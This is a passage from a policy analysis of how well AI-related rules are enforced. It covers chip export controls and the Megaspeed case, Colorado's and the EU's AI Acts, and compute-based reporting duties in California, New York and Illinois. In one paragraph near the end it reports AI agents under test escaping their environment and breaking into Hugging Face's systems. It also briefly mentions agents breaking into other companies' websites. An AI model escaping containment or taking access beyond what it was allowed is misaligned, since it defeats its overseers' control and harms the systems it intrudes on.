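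Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 BIS rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but left unclear whether that covered renting. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Many of the companies renting chips may have broken no rule, so this figure reflects the limits of the controls as well as weak enforcement.

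### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese customers such as Alibaba, according to Grunewald. American officials began investigating it in 2024 because they suspected it had also smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. Kessler had given Nvidia's top lawyer permission to speak to the investigators, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. This account comes from a congressional committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US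 government feedback*. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

Few people outside the industry paid attention until 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported on a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang. American intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, but returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. China denies that she is a spy, and Huang says he never believed she was.

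On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. American officials had begun investigating Megaspeed about two years earlier. On 20 November, the department's inspector general had opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

### The November rule on rented computing

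On 16 November, BIS released an interim rule on rented computing power. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal, but work on it began much earlier. Nvidia had said in July that a proposal to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia could materially affect its business.

Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other restricted countries. That equals about 750 H100s, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy without a licence. Data centres that already rent more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires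 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each sale.

Exporters must ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. This gives a small agency many more people checking customers, but exporters make money from the sale and so have a reason not to look too closely. By contrast, a bank that reports a shop's card payments to the tax authority has much less to lose from telling the truth.

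The rule could still fail in court. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule tightens the controls on paper, but it also adds to the agency's licensing and investigative work before Congress has approved the extra staff, so for now it has probably widened the gap between the agency's mandate and its capacity to enforce it.

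### Chip tracking in the defence bill

Several members of Congress wanted to go further, and by July 2026 lawmakers were already moving to put three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the bill. The demand for stricter rules therefore predated the scandal, but the scandal made them much more likely to pass.

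Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the three measures on 3 December, the last lawmaker who needed to do so. By the next day, congressional leaders hadn't released the defence bill's final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the text.

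The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similarly powerful chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would pressure allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

The Chip Security Act addresses the gap in enforcement capacity most directly. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to track where exported advanced chips are or to monitor who holds them. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. BIS now depends heavily on visits and on what buyers tell exporters. A location signal that the buyer couldn't fake would make it possible to verify where chips are without relying on the buyer's word.

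An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. The announcement doesn't show that the software can withstand a determined smuggler, but it weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible.

### Why evasion led to calls for stricter rules

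Chip smuggling helped supporters of the export controls, whereas in the causal chain evasion helps a mandate's opponents by making it look futile. Illegal drinking during Prohibition showed that many of the people the law was meant to govern had rejected it, but a Chinese company that smuggles in chips shows only that it wants them badly, as supporters of the controls had been saying. Those supporters blamed the failure on the Commerce Department rather than on the rules.

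National security can't be the whole explanation. The AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to keep advanced AI from America's adversaries, and the administration still withdrew it. In December 2025, when evidence of smuggling was already public, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The rules were therefore looser for a year despite the same gap in enforcement capacity, before that gap contributed to tightening them.

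Because few companies sell the restricted chips, supporters of the controls could propose a specific remedy for weak enforcement. Nvidia supplies so many of the chips that a tracking system from that company alone could cover a large share of them. Canada's gun registry, by contrast, needed accurate information from more than two million owners. The Wickersham Commission asked for more agents and money to enforce Prohibition, but even a much larger force couldn't have watched every household.

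Who a rule hurts may matter even more. The AI Diffusion Rule would have hurt American companies with plans to build abroad and dozens of friendly governments, both of which had influence in Washington. In India, the permission requirement threatened local start-ups just before an election. The 2026 proposals mainly hurt Chinese companies and foreign data centres, which have little influence in Congress. Nvidia would also lose less than before, since it had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. BIS exempted buyers with American headquarters from the licence for the five countries, which spared many of the companies that might have fought it.

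This explanation is hard to separate from the effects of the scandal, which weakened Nvidia just as Congress was settling the defence bill. Party politics also played a part. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, which gave Republican leaders a reason to pass their own version first. Huang still makes the company's main objection, that keeping American chips out of China gives Nvidia's rival Huawei a protected market in which to grow.

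Opposition could also return if weak administration harms more companies. Exporters selling to non-American buyers in Singapore or Brazil now need licences from the same agency that has made companies selling to China wait more than a year.

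## The Colorado and European AI Acts before enforcement

In 2024, Colorado and the European Union each passed a broad AI law that, unlike India's advisory and the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly didn't require companies to ask for permission. Companies could use AI for sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, as long as they managed the risks, kept records and informed the people affected. Lawmakers changed both laws before these duties applied. Colorado replaced its law with a much weaker one in May 2026, and a month later the EU postponed its start dates by 12 to 16 months.

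### What Colorado required

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring tool rejecting qualified older applicants more often than younger ones, whether or not anyone intended it. The law applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance or health care. It imposed duties on developers, which make such systems, and on deployers, which use them. It therefore covered banks, landlords and hospitals, whereas the later state laws on frontier developers cover only a few AI companies.

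Colorado's AI Act would have required a bank that used AI to screen loan applications to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and review it every year, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024). The bank would also have had to tell applicants about the AI, and give anyone it turned down an explanation and a chance to appeal. The system's developer would have had to document it and tell the state attorney general about credible reports of discrimination. Each violation could have cost up to $20,000. Businesses that used such systems but had fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from some of the duties.

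When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on 17 May 2024, he told legislators he was worried about its effect on the AI industry and about a "patchwork" of state rules, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Industry groups had asked him to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Within a month of the signing, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in an open letter to revise the law before it took effect in February 2026.

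### Enforcement without a budget

Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general no money to enforce the state's AI Act. Its budget analysts expected his department to handle complaints about AI alongside those about other deceptive trade practices, and to choose which ones to investigate within "available resources". They also assumed that developers and deployers would obey the law, so few cases would reach the courts.

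Complaints alone would probably have missed much of the discrimination the law was supposed to prevent. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the software treats older people worse, because she sees only her own result. The attorney general could demand a company's documents, but he had no extra staff to read them.

In May 2025, when legislators were considering an amended version of the law, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned that the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). He wanted to concentrate enforcement on developers and suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they were using AI. The enforcement warning came last in testimony that was mostly about the burden on companies and the risk of putting Colorado at a competitive disadvantage. He asked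 for a year's delay but did not ask for more staff.

The legislature did give Attorney General Phil Weiser money for other work. By January 2026, Colorado had led or joined 51 lawsuits against the Trump administration, and dozens of his staff at one point worked more than 60 hours a week on them. He had asked for about $600,000 to hire more people for these cases and received it, according to *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony to the Joint Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

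Most of the argument over public money was about the state's own cost of complying with the law, since state agencies also use software to make decisions. In 2024, the Judicial Department estimated that it would need 7.6 more staff, mainly in probation. Budget analysts disagreed because they interpreted "artificial intelligence system" more narrowly. By August 2025, the department had received half a position and no other agency had received anything, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025).

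Agencies asked for about $4.1 million and 18.2 staff in the next budget, including $2,993 for Weiser's department. McLeer (2026), in *Staff Figure Setting FY 2026-27*, advised legislators to refuse the request. The state's technology office hadn't supplied a list of the systems it thought the law covered, and the governor's officials read the law much more strictly than its sponsors did. A mid-sized employer would also have struggled to tell which software counted if the state's own lawyers and engineers couldn't agree. The vague definitions made the law more expensive to obey and harder to enforce.

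### A delay and then a lawsuit

Negotiations to revise the law repeatedly failed. In February 2025, a task force of legislators, companies and consumer groups reported "firm disagreements" on some of the main points, such as what duty companies should bear to prevent discrimination and whether they should get a chance to fix violations before facing penalties (Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, *Report and Recommendations*, 2025). A bill to amend the law failed that spring.

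Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session in August. Legislators introduced four rival bills, and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. A compromise seemed close on a Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez said the technology industry had changed its mind overnight, the Kiowa County Press reported. He gave up on changing the law's content and moved its start date to 30 June 2026. Most of the votes against the delay came from Democrats who thought the legislature was giving in to the industry, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

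In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department, through Executive Order 14365, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order cited Colorado's law as an example of excessive regulation, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI Act. It argued that designing an AI model is a form of protected speech, and that Colorado was forcing it to redesign its product to match the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to correct unintended differences between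 groups but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Weiser agreed with xAI to pause the case rather than fight the request to block the law, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April. xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until Weiser issued final rules, and he wouldn't enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. The parties had told the court that legislators might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The court therefore suspended enforcement without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

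### The replacement law

Rodriguez and other leading Democrats introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The House passed it by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May (PPC Land, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table, based mainly on summaries by Mondaq and The National Law Review, compares the two laws.

| Provision | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
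| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Yes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Notice whenever a consumer deals with an AI system | Yes | Dropped |
| Partial exemption for small deployers | Yes | Dropped |
| Notice that an automated tool influences a consequential decision | Yes | Kept |
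| Explanation, data correction and human review after an adverse decision | Yes | Kept, with a simpler explanation |
| Technical documents from developers to deployers | Yes | Kept, with less detail |
| 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement | No | Added, until 2030 |
| Rules dividing liability between developers and deployers | No | Added |

This was a reversal, because the new law is clearly weaker, even though it covers some small firms that the old one partly exempted. Companies must still follow Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, but they no longer have to look for bias in their systems. Rodriguez told a Senate committee that the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements", according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

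Enforcing the new law requires much less of the attorney general. His staff can look at a lender's application page to see whether it mentions automated decisions, whereas judging an impact assessment would take statistical expertise and access to the system. They will still have trouble finding a company that omits the notice and claims its software doesn't materially influence decisions. And since companies no longer have to report discrimination to him, he will know less about where to look.

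Colorado narrowed its enforcement capacity gap almost entirely by cutting the mandate. The department received $46,190 for the year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time lawyer to write the rules, and nothing for later years, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026). It had first estimated that it needed twice as many staff, then lowered its estimate, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026).

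The court's pause also covers any law that amends the 2024 one, so enforcement may have to wait for a ruling even after the new law takes effect in January.

### Why Colorado replaced its law

The Colorado law had never applied, so evasion can't have caused its replacement. Partisan turnover in the state can't explain it either, because Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office throughout, and Rodriguez sponsored both laws. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying and the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation. He didn't say that the law was unenforceable, although his helping to scrap his own law resembles the disillusionment we would expect among supporters if capacity gaps cause reversals.

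xAI's lawsuit can't explain most of what the new law contains, although the National Law Review suggests that it influenced the narrower approach. A working group that Polis had set up on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce published a draft in March, before xAI sued. According to Colorado Newsline, the bill was virtually identical to that draft, except that it gave companies less time to fix violations. The lawsuit probably helped the bill pass so quickly and by such a wide margin, because legislators who preferred the old law could no longer expect Weiser to enforce it that summer.

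The December order came early enough to influence the working group. But California, Texas and Utah went ahead with their AI rules despite the order, so federal pressure alone didn't force states to back down. Colorado was more vulnerable to that pressure because the order singled out its law and the state's leaders had been criticising the law since 2024.

Cost is the explanation that best fits the whole period. Companies complained about it before the law passed, and Polis still cited high costs for businesses and for state and local governments when he signed the delay in August 2025, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Weiser's warning about enforcement gave opponents another argument, and the final law treats deployers much as he had suggested. But legislators never tried giving him the staff to enforce the original duties, and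 more staff would have made those duties harder to ignore when companies objected to the duties themselves.

### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Examples include hiring software and AI that controls a safety function in a machine. Developers of these systems, which the Act calls providers, must manage risks, test their systems and document how they work. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into products a year later.

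The European AI Act describes duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, and an authority can use the same standard to check. But the European standards bodies were running late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what was expected of them. Several member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

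In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline for each group of systems. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, turned those deadlines into fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties now start on those dates even if the standards are unfinished.

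Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, about five weeks before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. Pala (2026) reported that lawmakers had hurried because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The law also banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people and kept the separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

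### Registering systems that claim an exemption

Lawmakers also argued about a public register of high-risk systems. A system used in a sensitive area is exempt if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. A program that sorts job applications into folders by date might qualify, while one that ranks the applicants wouldn't. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, but the 2024 Act still required those claiming the exemption to enter their systems in the EU's database.

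The Commission proposed to drop this registration duty to reduce paperwork. Providers would still have had to write down why they thought they were exempt, but an authority would have had to find them before it could ask for the document. Parliament and the Council restored the duty in their May 2026 deal, The Brussels Times reported.

A list of claimed exemptions lets an authority with few inspectors pick out the doubtful ones, such as a hiring tool whose maker calls it clerical but advertises that it finds the best candidates. Registration doesn't verify that a claim is true, and a dishonest provider may stay off the list. But providers have to assess their systems anyway, so removing the duty to register would have saved them little work and made a weak authority's job considerably harder.

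### More time, or a way out

Supporters of the delay described it as time to prepare. Parliament's stated aim was to prevent legal uncertainty, and the missing standards and authorities show the problem was real. National authorities also got until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies can test AI systems under supervision, which suggests some authorities were behind on more than one task.

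Critics saw the delay as a concession to industry, partly because Article 111 of the Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless the provider later changes them significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2030 to comply. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now had a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

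The exemption was already in the 2024 Act, but the delay gives providers of stand-alone systems another 16 months to qualify for it. It is unclear how many systems will stay exempt permanently. Companies update their software often, and a significant update would bring an old system under the Act. However, the provider will usually be the first to judge whether an update is significant, and it has an incentive to decide that it is not.

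A lack of capacity doesn't fully explain this part of the delay. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption, so that a hiring tool launched in 2027 would have had to comply from that December. Instead they moved the cut-off as well. They had a practical reason, since a company launching a product in early 2027 might not know what the standards will require and could face an expensive redesign. But the later cut-off favours the companies that asked for more time.

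Soares also cites figures from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. These figures show that companies had far more access, but not that the access decided the outcome. If the law favoured industry, it did so only to a limited extent, since the registration duty returned and most of the high-risk rules survived. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite complaint to Soares's critics, that the changes were mostly cosmetic and left an over-demanding law in place.

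The European change postpones the rules for systems launched after the new dates, but it may permanently exempt those launched during the delay. Compliance costs clearly mattered, since EU leaders presented the change as a way to cut burdens and make Europe more competitive. But the lack of enforcement capacity had more influence than in Colorado, because the missing standards gave even supporters of the Act a reason to accept a delay. No court had ruled against the Act, and no higher level of government was trying to strike it down.

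Compliance kept rising during the REAL ID delays, but the European delay gives companies less reason to comply early, and the number of exempt systems will grow until December 2027. Even a well-staffed authority would then have no power to apply the high-risk rules to many systems already in use.

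## Compute reporting and registration for AI developers

Colorado's AI laws apply to software that influences important decisions, while the rules for the most powerful AI models depend on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A developer that trains a model above a set threshold has to publish safety documents, notify an authority or register. A regulator therefore first needs to know a company's training compute, which the company calculates itself.

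### Estimating training compute

Regulators count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation:

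20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about six times the European 10^25 threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. The same chips would pass 10^26 after 145 days.

An outsider might count the chips and learn how long training lasted, but usually only the developer knows the utilisation. If this run had lasted 150 days, it would have used 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and 0.91 × 10^26 at 35 percent. Near a threshold, a small error or a convenient assumption can therefore determine whether the law applies.

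A second method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the first estimate. A regulator could compare the two results, but developers often keep parameter and token counts secret as well.

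Developers also have to decide which compute to count. The laws in California and New York include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Their definitions don't mention failed runs, small experiments or the compute used to generate training data, so two honest developers could reach different totals.

### The 2023 federal order

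In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), providers of computing services also had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and American cloud companies had to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

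In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip export controls, proposed to make the reports on models and clusters a quarterly requirement. It never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within days of taking office.

Partisan turnover best explains this reversal. The order covered a handful of companies, and it ended before anyone could find out how many would evade it. Ansari thinks it showed that a government can run a compute reporting system, but notes that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports were. The order was also unusually easy to reverse, because a new president could end it with a signature.

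### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the later delay for high-risk systems didn't apply to them.

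Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion, so the expected fine could be large even if the chance of detection were low.

The AI Office still depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a developer has to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but decides for itself which changes are material. Developers must give the office a detailed report when they put a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the main document is a general description of their safety procedures.

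### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. The veto led to a different approach, though it wasn't a reversal because the bill had never become law. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the state "trust but verify", with developers disclosing more and whistle-blowers and outside evaluators checking those disclosures.

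SB 53 did more for disclosure than for verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits, but only from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another Assembly analysis. Anthropic, a developer the law covers, supported the bill.

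New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). It lowered the penalties and replaced a compute-cost threshold with a revenue threshold, but it also created an office to oversee developers (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). Colorado had also rewritten its AI law before it took effect, but mainly by removing duties. New York's changes were more mixed, so it is hard to call them a reversal.

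Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The table compares the three state laws.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
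| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Frontier developers with less revenue have fewer duties, but in California and New York they must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

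None of the laws requires a developer to get a model approved. New York comes closest. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. This is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one, because the office doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe before the developer can use it.

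The statement has to name the developer's main owners, its offices and three people the state can contact. It doesn't have to include compute, although the state office may ask for more information. California's law doesn't require developers to report or publish their compute either, even though both states use compute to determine which developers their laws cover.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. In July 2026, in one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California's law, which was already in force, defines a critical safety incident as one that causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or one in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception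 provision excludes tests designed to provoke deception. It is therefore unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

### Staff and money for enforcement

New York has done the most to build an office capable of enforcing its law. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is more than 200 times what Colorado gave its attorney general to write rules for its new AI law, and New York's office has far fewer companies to supervise.

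DIGIT made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, a little over three months before enforcement was due to start (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, a technology lawyer, had been head of compliance at an AI security company. Staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and the governor promised more full-time staff within months, according to the radio station WRFA.

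The state has since opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. It has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital according to The Paypers, could give DIGIT technical expertise that a small office would struggle to hire. But the RAISE Act only entitles DIGIT to summaries of developers' assessments of their internal models, so the centre may need developers' cooperation to examine those models.

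The attorney general, Letitia James, will bring the court cases. On 17 November she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, and ten days later it was still looking for lawyers, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

California divided the administration of its law among existing agencies. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main job is responding to disasters, while the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year. Illinois also uses its emergency management agency but, like New York, allows large developers to be charged for the cost of administering the law. Such fees give an agency the budget that Colorado's attorney general lacked.

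There is little enforcement to judge so far, and New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect. States have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have brought or considered cases over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites. But states have generally relied on ordinary consumer-protection law, according to Legal 500. These cases show that states are willing to take on large developers, but they don't show that states can tell whether a safety report is true.

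The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A developer that fails to register in New York faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. In the deterrence model, a small fine can still deter violations if complying is easy and detection is likely. Registering takes little effort, and DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers, which anyone can compare with the well-known AI companies. The fines are much less likely to deter a developer from hiding a serious problem with a valuable model.

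### What regulators can check

The simplest facts to verify are whether a company exists, has more than $500 million in revenue and has published the required documents. California has no register of developers, but it can find well-known companies without one. A register is more useful for finding developers that sell little to the public. Kwon and Casper point out that a register identifies only the developer, not the models it uses internally.

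Compute is harder to check. The rules in the European Union, the 2023 American order and the United Kingdom's voluntary system all rely on figures from developers, and Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to verify them. California's law at least requires the Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the law's thresholds each year, whether someone other than the developer could verify who is covered, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

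Cloud companies could provide the best evidence available now. They already keep billing records of which chips a customer used, for how many hours and how the chips were connected. These records cover most of the quantities in the compute formula and come from someone other than the developer. But they would not cover a developer's own data centres, and no single provider would see all of a run split across several. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models, so their records of their own training runs would be self-reports too.

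Software can also recognise AI training from the way chips behave. Ansari describes classifiers that did this with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The users in that test were cooperative, and researchers haven't systematically tested the method on people trying to disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but they can't distinguish training from a climate simulation that uses as much power.

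A tamper-proof counter on each chip would measure compute directly. H100s already count operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to help engineers find faults, and they aren't secure against tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, so regulators can't rely on them for the laws that take effect in January 2027.

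Audits could reveal more about what a developer does with its models. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed the law. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

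The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too critical. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Illinois's audits begin two years before the date California had once chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. If auditors are scarce, the state could get reports that formally satisfy the law but reveal little, as happened when American states measured their own drivers' speeds.

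Employees may be the best source of information on a developer's internal models. The California and Illinois laws protect certain employees who report problems. Kwon and Casper found no such protections in New York's law. In September 2026, however, the state's attorney general opened a confidential portal and asked AI workers to use it, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Tips would be especially useful against false statements about risk, which outsiders can rarely disprove. But the California and New York laws exempt statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

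### Why lower thresholds are harder to enforce

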